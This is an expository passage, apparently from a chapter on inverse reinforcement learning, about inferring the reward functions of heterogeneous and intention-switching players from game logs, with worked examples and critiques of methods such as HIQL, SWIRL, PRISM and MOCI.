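A coarse division can predict a whole population surprisingly well. In the earlier example, players' weights on combat run evenly from 0 to 4. Dividing these players into four types, each covering one unit, leaves a variance of 1/12 within each type. By the approximation of Shirali and colleagues, replacing a type's members with their average shifts the predicted share who choose a one-unit combat quest over doing nothing by at most about 0.4 percentage points. Four types are therefore enough to forecast how many players will choose the quest, although BIC would have selected seven or fourteen. For an individual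 player, the predicted probability can be off by as much as 12 percentage points, so a companion character with a long record of one player would predict better by estimating that player's own weights.

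## Players whose aims change during play

A player may spend an hour killing monsters and then go looking for unmapped valleys. The models in the previous sections assign each player, or at least each trajectory, a single fixed reward function. When applied to a session like this one, they can infer a type of player that matches no real player.

### A player, a session or a moment

In the quest example, fighters have reward weights (4, 0) and explorers (0, 4). Suppose some players begin every session as fighters and end it as explorers. One such session has 40 quests: 17 Fight and 3 Mixed in the first hour, then 17 Explore and 3 Mixed in the second. The table shows how well four explanations fit this session.

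| Explanation of the session | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| A fighter throughout | −85.6 |
| An explorer throughout | −85.6 |
| A third type, fitted to sessions like this one | −40.5 |
| A fighter for 20 quests, then an explorer | −17.6 |

If the log contains many such sessions and each gets one label, EM with three types will produce the third type. Its weights are about (−5.2, −5.2), so these players seem to dislike both combat and exploration. This is the pooled reward again, now produced by mixing two hours of one person's play. With one label per session, the fit does not depend on the order of the quests, even though that order reveals the switch. The last explanation beats the third type by 23 units, and specifying which of the 39 gaps between quests contained the switch reduces this lead by only about 4.

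The best unit to label is the longest period over which a player's aims stay the same. If aims last for months, one label per player uses all the evidence. One label per session suits a player who fights on weekdays and explores on Sundays. One label per moment can follow any change, but a single move provides little evidence of the player's aim, and a Mixed quest provides none. Labelling every move independently is also equivalent to having each player choose only once, the case in which EM converged to the wrong rewards. A model that labels each moment therefore needs an assumption about how a player's aim at one moment relates to their aim at the next.

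### The hidden-intention model

At each step t the player has an intention zₜ, one of K reward functions, and acts on the softmax policy for that reward. The intention may then change. The probability of a sequence of intentions together with the recorded actions is

P(z₁) × Π P(zₜ|the past) × Π π(aₜ|sₜ, zₜ)

where the first product starts at the second step. Summing over all possible sequences of intentions gives the likelihood of the log. EM works as it does for whole trajectories, except that each action now has its own responsibilities. The models below differ mainly in the middle factor, the rule for switching.

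These models all compute each policy as if the player's current intention will last forever. If a player clears a cave of monsters in order to explore the tunnels behind it, exploring is the aim throughout, but the model may infer that the aim changed from fighting to exploring.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2015) lets the chance that a player switches intentions depend on the current intention and state. The researchers can estimate this chance separately for each state or calculate it from the state's features. The feature-based method also covers states that nobody in the log visited. In one simulation, a traveller had a 27% chance of giving up on the destination at a barrier and almost never gave up elsewhere. When the researchers removed every trajectory that passed one of the barriers, the model still predicted switching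 there accurately.

Nguyen and colleagues also fitted two rewards to 59 taxi trips in Singapore, all with the same origin and destination. One reward favoured driving straight there, and the other a detour along particular roads. Drivers with the detour reward tended to keep it at low speed and switch to the other reward at high speed. EM with one label per trip missed the detour and found two similar rewards for driving straight there. The switching model also fitted the trips better, but they scored both models on all 59 trips, including those used for fitting, which favours the model with more parameters.

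### Smooth change or sudden switches

In 2022, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, replaced switches with gradual change. Their method, dynamic inverse reinforcement learning (DIRL), uses a few "goal maps" uₖ(s), each of which gives every state a reward. The reward at time t is

rₜ(s) = Σₖ αₖ,ₜ uₖ(s), where each weight αₖ,ₜ equals αₖ,ₜ₋₁ plus a small random step.

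The method was tested on mice that had run freely for seven hours in a dark labyrinth with 127 nodes. In a group of ten thirsty mice, the weight on a "water" map started high and fell, while the weight on a "home" map rose and exceeded it after about six seconds.

DIRL's weights vary with the time since the trajectory began, in the same way for every trajectory. The mice varied too much for that, so Ashwood and colleagues first used clustering to select 200 similar runs. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) notes that DIRL is unsuitable for animals moving freely without repeated runs of equal length. Most game sessions also lack such runs. If players change from fighting to exploring at different times, DIRL must fit a single reward to all of them even when some have changed and others have not. DIRL would suit a timed match in which everybody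 gathers resources early and attacks late.

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) returned to sudden switches in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*. Their method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), models intentions as a Markov chain, so the next intention depends only on the present one, through a table of switching probabilities. The program finds the responsibilities at step t by combining evidence from the moves before and after that step.

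Suppose fighters and explorers each switch to the other type with probability 5% after every quest. If we see only one choice and it is Explore, the player is an explorer with probability 98%. If the same Explore comes between two Fights, the player was a fighter at that moment with probability 78%, because one odd choice is more likely than two switches in a row.

On the runs that Ashwood and colleagues had selected, HIQL found a "thirsty" and a "tired" intention and predicted held-out runs better than DIRL. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the mice's changes of aim are better described by a step than by a smooth curve. But HIQL also lets each run switch at its own time, whereas DIRL uses the same timetable for every run, so the comparison does not show which difference explains the better predictions. Zhu and colleagues also kept whichever of HIQL's ten random starts did best on the held-out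 runs, which makes its score somewhat too high.

### Memory

A mouse that has just drunk and a mouse that has just reached the water are in the same place but may want different things. The labyrinth's port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk had little reason to stay. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) handles this with SWIRL (switching IRL), in which the reward depends on the last L states as well as on the intention. Switching between intentions depends on the current state, as in the model by Nguyen and colleagues.

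This made it unnecessary to select similar runs. Ke and colleagues cut the thirsty mice's records into 238 trajectories of 500 steps each, compared with about 20 steps in the earlier studies. With L = 2 they found three intentions: water, home and explore. In the explore intention, a mouse already at the port valued leaving at 1.0 and staying at 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. Many rewards in games also depend on what the player has already done. For example, a chest is worth nothing once the player has opened it.

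This kind of memory takes a lot of computation, because two steps of history turn 127 states into 16,129 combinations. Histories of three and four steps predicted the labyrinth mice's behaviour even better. But for mice wandering in an empty arena, adding history made predictions worse. Ke and colleagues suspect this happened because their data preparation had merged repeated behaviours, which left uneven time gaps between steps.

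PRISM, the method in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, replaces the fixed window with a recurrent neural network. The network reads the trajectory one step at a time and keeps a running summary hₜ, from which it calculates a probability fₖ(hₜ) for each intention. The responsibility of intention k for step t is

wₜₖ = fₖ(hₜ) πₖ(aₜ|sₜ) / Σⱼ fⱼ(hₜ) πⱼ(aₜ|sₜ)

This has the same form as the responsibility for a whole trajectory. The network's probability fₖ replaces the population share ρₖ, and the probability of a single action replaces the probability of all the actions in the trajectory.

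Suppose that after an hour of fighting the network assigns the fighting intention a probability of 90%, and the player then chooses Explore. A fighter makes this choice with probability 1.5% and an explorer with probability 82%, so the responsibility of fighting falls to 0.9 × 0.015 / (0.9 × 0.015 + 0.1 × 0.82), or about 14%. If the network had assigned fighting 99%, the responsibility would fall only to 64%, and the model would treat the choice as a probable lapse.

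Once the network has produced its probabilities, the program can calculate each step's responsibilities separately, without working forwards and backwards through the trajectory. However, it cannot use later moves to correct the label of an earlier one, as it could with a Markov chain.

### The frustrated traveller and the thirsty mice

The first test of PRISM used a simulated traveller on a five-by-five grid. The traveller heads for the far corner but may give up and return to the start. A hidden frustration counter c rises by one at every barrier, and the probability of changing aims is 0.15c, capped at 0.9. The first barrier causes a change 15% of the time and the fourth 60% of the time. The counter returns to zero after a change. A Markov chain over intentions cannot model this behaviour because it does not keep a count of barriers.

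PRISM predicted held-out trajectories best, and its estimate of the traveller's intention followed the hidden counter. HIQL was a close second at predicting trajectories. The next table shows how far each method's policies fell short under the true rewards, so lower is better.

| Method | Heading for the goal | Giving up |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, two intentions | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| HIQL, two intentions | 2.51 | 6.12 |
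| One reward, fitted in the same way | 2.06 | 6.74 |

Modelling the switch helped infer the players' aim of giving up. For the main aim, a model with a single reward did slightly better than either switching model, although the text of the PRISM paper states that PRISM had the lowest error for both aims. Even with 1,024 trajectories, the gain from including a memory of frustration was modest.

The second test used the same data as SWIRL, 238 trajectories from ten mice. With three intentions, PRISM again found water, home and explore. Its average held-out log-likelihood was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL with L = 2. If these are natural logarithms per move, the typical probability given to the mouse's actual move was about 52% with PRISM and 48% with SWIRL.

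This comparison has two weaknesses. It left out the versions of SWIRL with longer memories, which scored higher than L = 2. More seriously, the network's input at each step included the action taken at that step. If the researchers calculated the held-out score from output produced with this input, PRISM already had some information about the moves it was predicting. In the extreme case, a network with this input could assign one intention to each of the labyrinth's four actions and predict perfectly without learning anything about motives. The held-out score did keep improving with every added intention, from −0.87 with one to −0.52 with six, so it gives little guidance on how many aims the mice had.

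### From mice and robot arms to players

The three labyrinth intentions are believable because they can be checked against what the experimenters knew. The experimenters had made the mice thirsty and knew where the water was, and the segments labelled "water" tend to end there. The results show that switching models can find a few strong drives without labels in a small, fully recorded world. Human players act for weaker and more numerous reasons, few of which produce evidence as clear as a visit to a water port. A labyrinth of 127 nodes is also tiny compared with even a simple dungeon.

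PRISM's third test was closer to human behaviour than the earlier tests because it used recordings of robot arms that people controlled remotely. With four intentions, the method divided the recordings into approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling. The boundaries were consistent across objects and settings. But somebody who reaches for a cup, grasps it and carries it to a shelf wants the cup on the shelf throughout. In a game, the same method might divide a treasure hunter's evening into travelling, fighting and selling, and a designer could mistake three stages of one plan for three motives. A reward for treasure that also predicts the travelling and fighting would be a better explanation.

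None of this shows that people's aims change in steps, or that a typical player has three aims. The taxi trips are the only data here in which people chose freely between aims, and they all come from one route.

### Fixed types or one population of switchers

If half the sessions in a log are fighting sessions and half are exploring sessions, the players may be fighters and explorers in equal numbers, or every player may fight in half of their sessions and explore in the rest. A log without player identities looks the same in both cases. If the log identifies players, one can distinguish the cases by comparing pairs of sessions by the same player with pairs by different players.

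| Population | Same player, same aim | Different players, same aim | Variation between players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed types | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Half fight in 80% of sessions, half in 20% | 68% | 50% | 36% |
| Everybody switches alike | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The last column is (A − B) / (1 − B), where A and B are the two rates of agreement. It is the share of the variation in aims that comes from lasting differences between players. The middle row is probably the most realistic, since people can have lasting leanings and still change their minds. For reward weights instead of labels, the equivalent is the variance of players' averages divided by the total variance, after removing estimation error from both.

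The two sessions should be far apart. If everybody switches between two aims with probability 5% after each quest, a player's aims match 95% of the time in consecutive quests, 56% of the time in quests 20 apart, and barely more than 50% of the time in quests 50 apart. As the gap grows, agreement between a player's sessions falls to the level found between different players if everybody switches this way, but levels off above it if players have lasting types or leanings. Both sessions should also come from the same version of the game, since an update can change everybody's play at once.

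Labelling errors make players look more changeable than they are. If labels are right 90% of the time and no player's aim changes, two labels for the same player match only 82% of the time, and differences between players appear to account for 64% of the variation instead of 100%. One can estimate the error by labelling the odd-numbered and even-numbered quests of a short stretch separately. The player's aim is nearly always the same in both sets, so most disagreements between the two labels are mistakes.

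A more thorough test fits a model in which each player type has its own switching rule. Models with fixed types or with one switching rule for all players are special cases of it. The researcher fits all three models to players' early sessions and predicts their later ones. If a player's early sessions improve the predictions beyond what the common switching rule and the latest few moves provide, the players differ in lasting ways. A companion character should then remember last month's play rather than go only by the last few minutes.

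Most studies of switching assumed that the players were alike and did not test this. Nguyen and colleagues gave all the taxi drivers the same two rewards and the same switching rule, and the labyrinth studies pooled the data from their mice. Zhu and colleagues came closest to comparing individuals in another experiment, in which nine mice chose between two water spouts and the rewarded spout changed from time to time. They fitted a model with three intentions to all the mice together, then refitted it to each mouse separately. The results were similar across mice, but each refit started from the shared solution, which may have kept them close together.

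## What play data can separate: types, skill, beliefs and opportunity

One choice per player cannot reveal hidden types. In the quest example, 41.7% of players choose Fight whether the population is half fighters and half explorers or every player follows the pooled reward. A second choice from each player separates the two cases. A fighter picks Fight twice with probability 0.82 × 0.82 and an explorer almost never does, so about 34% of the mixed population fights twice. If every player followed the pooled reward, about 17% would fight twice (0.417 × 0.417).

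### How many choices per player

Two choices show that players differ, but may not show how. Suppose the log records only whether each chosen quest was Fight.

| Population | Fight once out of one | Twice out of two | Three times out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody follows the pooled reward | 41.7% | 17.4% | 7.3% |
| Half fight 82.0% of the time, half 1.5% | 41.7% | 33.6% | 27.5% |
| 40% fight 91.0% of the time, 60% fight 8.9% | 41.7% | 33.6% | 30.2% |

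The last two populations look the same until the third choice. Two types have three unknowns (one population share and two rates of fighting), and two choices per player give only two independent frequencies. A third choice gives the third. With 1,000 players, chance alone moves the last column by about 1.4 percentage points, so 27.5% and 30.2% are hard to tell apart, but 10,000 players are enough to distinguish them easily.

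Recording all three quests helps somewhat. Pairs of choices then put the fighters' share between 48% and 52%, but the gap between a type's two reward weights could still be anything from 3.3 upwards. The true gap is 4.

*Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2009) gives general conditions under which a log of play determines each type's share of the players and its choice probabilities, without assuming a particular reward or choice rule. Whether the conditions hold depends on how many choices each person makes, how many different situations they choose in, and how differently the types respond when the situation changes. In a simple case, three choices per person are enough if there are at least as many situations as types and the types respond differently enough.

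For two types, "differently enough" means that they fight at different rates in at least one situation. Three types need two situations, and their pairs of rates must not lie on a straight line. Suppose fighters fight 90% of the time in caves and 70% in valleys, while explorers fight 10% of the time in caves and 30% in valleys. A third type that fights half the time in both places lies midway between the other two, so the guarantee does not hold. It would hold if the third type instead fought 20% of the time in valleys. The types must also differ in the first record of each player, or a fourth choice is needed.

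Varied situations are an easy substitute for long logs. An earlier version of the work, Kasahara and Shimotsu's *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (2006), gives formulas for the largest number of types the method can handle when each choice has two options.

| Different situations | Choices per player | Most types |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
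| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 |

The table assumes that actions have the same consequences for every type, that the previous choice has no direct effect on the next, and that any situation can follow any other. Movement on a map violates the last condition, because a player can't get from a cave to the far coast in one step. The condition is more plausible when each record is a separate quest chosen from a menu. If the types can face different consequences, or if past choices affect present ones, the guarantee requires at least six observations per player. The cola study meets this requirement because it kept only households with more than ten purchases.

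All of this concerns choice probabilities. Once these are known for each type, inferring the rewards becomes K ordinary IRL problems, each with the same ambiguities as inferring a single player's reward.

### Comparing one type with another

The numbering of the types is arbitrary. EM may label the fighters type 1 in one run and type 2 in the next, and both labelings fit the data with the same likelihood. Three types can appear in six orders. This label swapping does no harm within one run, but a researcher who averages type 1's weights over many runs may average (4, 0) with (0, 4) and report (2, 2) for both types.

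Kasahara and Shimotsu suggest ordering types by their population shares, which works if no two shares are equal. Fighters and explorers have equal shares, so estimates of 49% and 51% could easily swap between runs. Matching types by what they would choose from a fixed menu is safer. This keeps the numbering consistent, but meaningful names for the types have to come from outside the fit.

Matching the types does not yet make their rewards comparable, because each reward is fixed only up to shaping and the scale of choice noise. To deal with shaping, the researcher has to use the same zero point for every type. Suppose two identical players each make one isolated choice, and both value logging out at 0, exploring at 1 and fighting at 2. If the researcher sets logging out to zero for one player and exploring to zero for the other, fighting comes out at 2 for the first and 1 for the second,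 so the first player appears to like fighting twice as much.

A common anchor removes that error but leaves the noise. Cao and colleagues assume that the researcher knows the noise level, which nobody knows for a real player. Two players with weights of (2, 1) and (4, 2) may differ in how much they care, or they may care equally but differ in how erratically they choose.

The ratio of two weights doesn't depend on the noise. Both of these players would give up two units of exploration for one of combat, and a designer can compare such exchange rates across types. The payments in the cola study worked the same way, with money as the common unit. But exchange rates only compare tastes within the game, so a designer can't use them to tell whether fighters enjoy the game more than explorers do.

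### Skill

Players with the same reward may still play differently. The softmax model weights the value of each possible next state by its probability, so players' choices depend on what they can do and what they expect to happen, as well as what they want. If the researcher gets the probabilities wrong, the error distorts the inferred reward.

The formula for the reward shows how large the error is. For any chosen values V, Cao and colleagues show that the only reward consistent with a policy is log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′), with the noise set to one unit. Let B be the probabilities the player acts on and T the ones the researcher uses. With the same V,

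inferred reward − true reward = γ Σ (B(s′|s,a) − T(s′|s,a)) V(s′)

If a player expects worse results from an action than the researcher assumes, the researcher will conclude that the player dislikes the action.

Suppose winning a fight is worth 5 to everybody, losing is worth nothing, and exploring is worth a safe 2. A veteran wins 80% of fights, so a fight is worth 4 on average, and the veteran chooses to fight 88% of the time. A novice wins 30%, so a fight is worth 1.5 on average, and the novice chooses to fight 38% of the time. A researcher who applies the veteran's win rate to everybody will wrongly infer that winning is worth 1.9 to the novice.

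The researcher can usually settle this case from the log, which records who won, by estimating a win rate for each type and using it in that type's transition rule. Novices who avoid fights leave few to count, so battles that every player must fight, such as those in a tutorial, give a fairer measure.

Skill at planning is much harder to see. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether slow levellers in World of Warcraft enjoyed their quests or didn't know a faster way, and they leave differences in ability to future work. Logs that link each person's characters could help. Someone who levels a second character much faster was probably slow the first time because they didn't know a faster way, while someone who knows a faster way but returns to the slow quests probably likes them.

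Inferring what players want from their logs requires some assumption about their competence. A player who leans towards the best quest under weights (4, 0) and a player who leans equally strongly towards the *worst* quest under weights (−4, 0) produce identical logs. Armstrong and Mindermann argued in 2018 that even a preference for simple explanations is not enough to infer what irrational agents want. In practice, researchers assume that players try to get what they want and mostly succeed, which is reasonable for people who choose to play. This assumption is least safe for the details of a complicated strategy.

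### Beliefs about the game

Now suppose a valley contains a chest worth 3 to the player, and the walk there takes away 1 in reward. The chest is full 90% of the time, but the player thinks it is full only 20% of the time. The trip therefore seems worth −0.4 to the player, who makes it 40% of the time. A researcher who assumes the player knows the true odds will infer that the chest is worth about 0.7.

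Showing the player the true odds would separate the two explanations. If the low figure came from a false belief, the player will start making the trip 85% of the time. If the player already knew the odds and the chest is worth only 0.7 to them, their behavior won't change. For the shooter players who kept running out of ammunition, an on-screen hint would have been an easy test.

A log without such an experiment may still show when a player could have learned something, for example by opening the chest for the first time. Comparing play before and after that moment is informative but confounded, because players who discover things early are disproportionately those who like exploring. A studio can avoid this problem by showing the hint to a random half of the players.

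### Unequal access

Players also differ in what the game lets them do. A quest may require a certain level, a paid expansion or four friends who are online. A fighter with weights (4, 0) might find the Fight quest locked half the time. While it is locked, the fighter chooses Mixed 92% of the time and Explore 8%. Over the whole log, the shares are 41% Fight, 5% Explore and 54% Mixed. If the researcher assumes that all three quests were always available, the fit returns weights of about (7.8, 5.6), giving exploration a large positive weight when its true weight is zero.

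To prevent the error, the log has to record which actions were available to the player as well as which one they chose. V(s) in the softmax formula then sums over only the available actions, so a locked quest is left out and the fit recovers (4, 0). Most studios could easily log this, but someone working from a published data set may have to guess what each player could reach.

Changes in access can look like changes in motive. The weight on advancement jumped after the 2008 expansion, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the higher level cap and to new character classes that gave people a reason to start more characters and level them up. They suggest that the weight on competition rose because players were trying out these characters against one another.

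### Habit

As the cola study showed, repeated choices can come from lasting tastes as well as from habit, which economists call state dependence. Both can produce the same frequencies for pairs of consecutive choices. Suppose that everyone in one population repeats their previous choice 80% of the time. In another, nobody has a habit, but half the players fight 88.7% of the time and the other half 11.3%. In both populations, players fight half the time overall and consecutive choices match 80% of the time.

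Habit and lasting tastes predict different choices after a player switches activities. Among players who fought and then explored, 20% fight next if choices follow habit, because only the last choice matters. If choices reflect lasting tastes, 50% fight next, because the earlier fight and the later exploration cancel out as evidence of what the player prefers.

An event that makes everybody explore for one day distinguishes habit from lasting tastes even more clearly. If habit drives play, 80% of players still explore the next day, 68% the day after and 61% the day after that. If lasting tastes drive it, the fighters go straight back to fighting. Lasting differences can be large. Chen and colleagues, who ran the cola study, cite research on young men's careers in which unobserved endowments accounted for 90% of the variation in lifetime utility.

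Real players probably have both tastes and habits. A model can include both, as the cola model did, but it needs longer logs.

### A shared reward with personal additions

Some IRL models divide the reward itself into a part that everybody shares and a part that differs. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, apply this idea to people who teach robots. The demonstrators share a task reward, and personal strategy rewards account for their different ways of doing the task. In symbols, person i has the reward

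rᵢ(s,a) = r_task(s,a) + r_strategy,ᵢ(s,a)

This is attractive when the players share a task, because every demonstration helps to estimate the task reward and the personal parts have to explain only the rest. If one explorer rides to a valley and another walks there, the two could share one task reward instead of being treated as two types.

However, behaviour depends only on the sum of the task reward and the strategy reward. Adding any amount to the task reward and subtracting it from everybody's strategy reward changes no predicted move, so dividing the sum requires a further rule. A natural rule is to make the strategy rewards average to zero across players. With equal numbers of fighters and explorers, the shared weights are (2, 2), and the strategy weights are (2, −2) for fighters and (−2, 2) for explorers. If 90% of the players are fighters, the shared weights become (3.6, 0.4), although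 each type's tastes are the same as before.

In this example, the "task" is only the mean reward. For a robot arm that has to hit a ball over a net, the shared part of the reward means something regardless of which people are in the data. The same may be true of reaching the exit in a puzzle game. In an open world, where players set their own goals, there may be no common task to find.

### Shared limits and personal tastes

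Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, separate what players want from what nobody may do. Their method, MOCI, assumes K types with their own reward weights and one set of forbidden states C that applies to everybody. A trajectory that enters C has probability zero. Any other trajectory has probability

P(τ|C,θₖ) = exp(θₖ·f(τ)) / Z(C,θₖ)

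where Z now adds up only the permitted trajectories. EM sorts the trajectories and refits the weights as usual. After each refit, the program looks at the states that nobody visited and forbids the one that raises the likelihood most, and it continues until the gain falls below a threshold.

Forbidding an unvisited state can never lower the likelihood, because it removes only trajectories that nobody took. Suppose the model gives a 10% probability to trajectories that cross a certain tile, and no player crosses it. Forbidding the tile raises the log-likelihood by 0.105 per trajectory, more than the threshold of 0.05 that the researchers used in one test. But if the tile is open and 20 players each have a 10% chance of crossing it, there is a 12% chance that none of them will, and MOCI would then wrongly forbid it.

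This happened in their experiments. Two simulated walkers, one preferring grass and the other rocks, each supplied ten trajectories, and neither was allowed on water. MOCI correctly marked the water as forbidden and recovered both preferences, but it also forbade several ordinary tiles that neither walker had crossed. It learned a negative weight on water for both walkers, which Shah and colleagues count as a success. But once every water tile is forbidden, no permitted trajectory contains water, so the weight has no effect and is not evidence of the walkers' preferences.

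MOCI's error in identifying constraints was 0.027, against 0.25 and 0.36 for two methods that assume a single type. Its separate types can explain little of that advantage, because in another test, over 50 simulated data sets, MOCI's error was 0.027 with one type and 0.023 with two. The second type raised the average log-likelihood per trajectory from −203.73 to −203.70, a total gain of less than one unit over 20 trajectories. Under BIC, adding a type would require a gain of at least six.

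The assumption that all players face the same limits also rules out unequal access, which is the more common problem in a game. A studio already knows where the walls in its game are, but it may not know which players were unable to enter a zone at a particular time. A shared set C cannot represent that difference between players.

### One reward, unequal expertise

Other models assume that all players share one true reward but differ in competence. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, also assume that the researcher knows an upper limit on how far each player falls short of optimal. If a player takes path A and the limit is 0.1, the method rules out every reward under which another path beats A by more than 0.1. The true reward must be among those that remain after this is done for every player.

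The method does not need any expert demonstrators. Kim and colleagues tested it on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that could shorten the route to a goal. A demonstrator who did not know about a portal walked as if it weren't there. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, and in the other, each knew only one portal, different from the others'. The table shows how far the truly optimal route falls short under the recovered reward, so 0 is perfect.

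| Demonstrators' knowledge | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more portal each time | Ruling out rewards | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| One more portal each time | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| A different single portal each | Ruling out rewards | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| A different single portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the second version, 19 of the 20 demonstrators ignore any given portal. The maximum-entropy method infers from this that portals are unattractive, and adding more demonstrators of the same kind does not correct this. This is the same mistake about beliefs as in the chest example, on a larger scale. The experiment did not include the fairest comparison, a maximum-entropy model that gives each demonstrator their own beliefs about the portals.

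The bounds are the weak point. Kim and colleagues recognise that the bounds may be unknown, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while watching how well the result performs. In a game it is hard to say what a bound means, because a player's distance from the optimum depends on the reward that the researcher is trying to find. Given fighters and explorers together, the method would look for a reward under which both groups play nearly optimally, and so would treat a difference in taste as a lack of skill.

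Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, estimate expertise instead of asking for it. They assume that every demonstrator's record mixes the same two ingredients, moves from one optimal policy and moves from one suboptimal policy. Demonstrator i has an unknown share αᵢ of optimal moves:

ρᵢ(s,a) = αᵢ ρ_optimal(s,a) + (1 − αᵢ) ρ_suboptimal(s,a)

where ρ is how often each state and action occurs. A neural network learns to guess who made each move. Moves that are typical of some demonstrators and rare in others reveal the two ingredients, and the program alternates between scoring the moves and re-estimating the shares.

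On simulated robots, the method estimated the shares of optimal moves with errors below 0.004 when those shares ranged from 10% to 90%. When all the shares lay between 5% and 15%, the errors rose to between 0.03 and 0.13, and in the worst case only 43% of the moves labelled optimal really were. Later training against the simulator corrected most of the wrong labels. The researchers had made the data by mixing the moves of two trained programs, exactly as the formula assumes, so human players would be a harder test.

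The formula is symmetrical, so the program may swap the labels of the two ingredients and rank the worst demonstrator as the best. Pan and colleagues corrected this by asking an expert to check a few moves, and found that checking one move worked about as well as checking five.

The same symmetry shows that the log contains little information about skill itself. Relabelling "optimal" as "fighting" and "suboptimal" as "exploring" would make the formula describe players who divide their time differently between two equally sensible aims, without changing the fit or the estimated shares. Interpreting a difference between players as a difference in skill requires the expert's answer, and no expert can provide one for a matter of taste.

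### The same players in a changed game

Play in a new version of the game can supply evidence that no amount of play in the old version contains. Cao and colleagues showed that two sufficiently different environments determine a reward up to a constant, but their result is hard to apply as stated because it requires checking a condition on all possible value functions. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns that condition into a test that a computer can run.

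If the reward is the same in both versions, the formula for the reward must give the same answer in each:

log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ Σ T₁(s′|s,a) V₁(s′) = log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ Σ T₂(s′|s,a) V₂(s′)

The policies π₁ and π₂ come from the log, and the unknowns are the two sets of values, V₁ and V₂. A grid with 100 cells and four actions gives 400 equations in 200 unknowns. They determine the reward up to a constant exactly when 199 of the equations are independent. In a simulated grid, this condition held when a move went to a random neighbouring cell 40% of the time in one version and 20% in the other. Checking the condition requires only the transition rules, so a studio could find out before releasing a patch whether it would learn anything about rewards from it.

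Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of versions of a game is enough to recover the full reward if part of the game, like the weather, changes regardless of what the player does. A player who gets a bonus whenever it rains behaves just like one who doesn't, because neither can make it rain. Assuming that the reward depends only on a few features listed in advance can make it recoverable. In a model of a firm whose productivity drifts by itself, two versions were enough to determine the exact reward when the researchers assumed that it was a weighted sum of three known features.

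Play in a new version of a game can be predicted without fully identifying the reward. Data from the existing versions is enough if watching people play the new one would not rule out any more reward functions. In a grid with wind from varying directions, records of play under four wind patterns were enough to predict optimal play under any other pattern, although the reward remained ambiguous.

These results concern players who share one reward. With hidden types, the log should cover the same players before and after the change, so that each player's responsibilities can be based on play in both versions. Two types may play identically before a patch and differently after it. For example, some players may walk down a tunnel to reach the monster, and others because they like the tunnel. The patch also provides the variety of situations that Kasahara and Shimotsu's conditions require. Including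 everyone who plays either version is riskier because an expansion attracts new players, and the resulting change in the mix of types can be mistaken for a change in the types themselves.

Rolland and colleagues suggest that one person in a changing environment can stand in for several experts if the reward stays fixed and the person adapts. But in the first days after a patch, many players still act on beliefs about the old version, so those days are better evidence about learning than about rewards. Large updates also tend to change abilities, information and access at once, as the 2008 expansion did. A small change shown to a random half of the players is more useful, because the two halves have the same mix of types and differ only in what the designers altered.

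## Checking the recovered rewards

An analysis might report four player types, each with reward weights, a population share and a name such as "explorers". The names will sound plausible even if the analysis failed, because almost any set of weights suggests some kind of person. Judging the analysis requires measures of how close its results are to the truth, and tests that it could fail.

### The measures and what they miss

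Held-out likelihood can be computed on any log because it doesn't require knowing the true rewards, and it can also help to choose K. But it only measures how well the recovered rewards predict choices in the current game. In the quest example, the pooled reward of about (−4.6, −4.6) predicts a single choice by each new player exactly as well as the true mixture of fighters and explorers does.

If the true groups are known, as they are for simulated players, one can also check the sorting. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) looks at pairs of players. Let T be the share of pairs that belong to the same true group, F the share that the analysis puts in the same type, and A the share for which both hold. If the types had nothing to do with the groups, A would be about T × F. The index is

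ARI = (A − TF) / (½(T + F) − TF)

so a perfect sorting scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. Normalised mutual information (NMI) instead measures how much one set of labels reveals about the other:

NMI = I(U,V) / ½(H(U) + H(V))

where I is the mutual information between the true labels U and the fitted labels V, and H is the entropy of each. NMI does not correct for chance. If ten fighters and ten explorers each get a type of their own, the NMI is 0.38, although the analysis has grouped nobody. The ARI is 0. Snoswell and colleagues use a version of mutual information that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. It also works directly on responsibilities, so the researcher doesn't have to round a player who is 70% fighter up to a fighter.

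These scores can be high even when the analysis misses a type. If a population is 49% fighters, 49% explorers and 2% traders, and the analysis groups the traders with the fighters, the ARI is still 0.96. The scores also don't measure how accurate the recovered rewards are. CoMI-IRL sorted the robot arm's movements better than Ess-InfoGAIL did but recovered less accurate rewards.

Expected value difference (EVD) tests a recovered reward by acting on it. It is the "value lost" of earlier sections:

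EVD = value of the best policy for the true reward − value of the best policy for the recovered reward

with both values measured by the true reward. A fighter's true weights are (4, 0). If the analysis returns (1, 0.9), the best quest under those weights is Mixed, and the fighter loses 1.6 units. If it returns (1, −5), the best quest is Fight, and the EVD is zero, although the analysis has wrongly concluded that fighters hate exploring. The mistake would show only if the designers removed Fight and let players do nothing. The recovered reward would then choose nothing, and the fighter would lose the 2.4 units that Mixed is worth.

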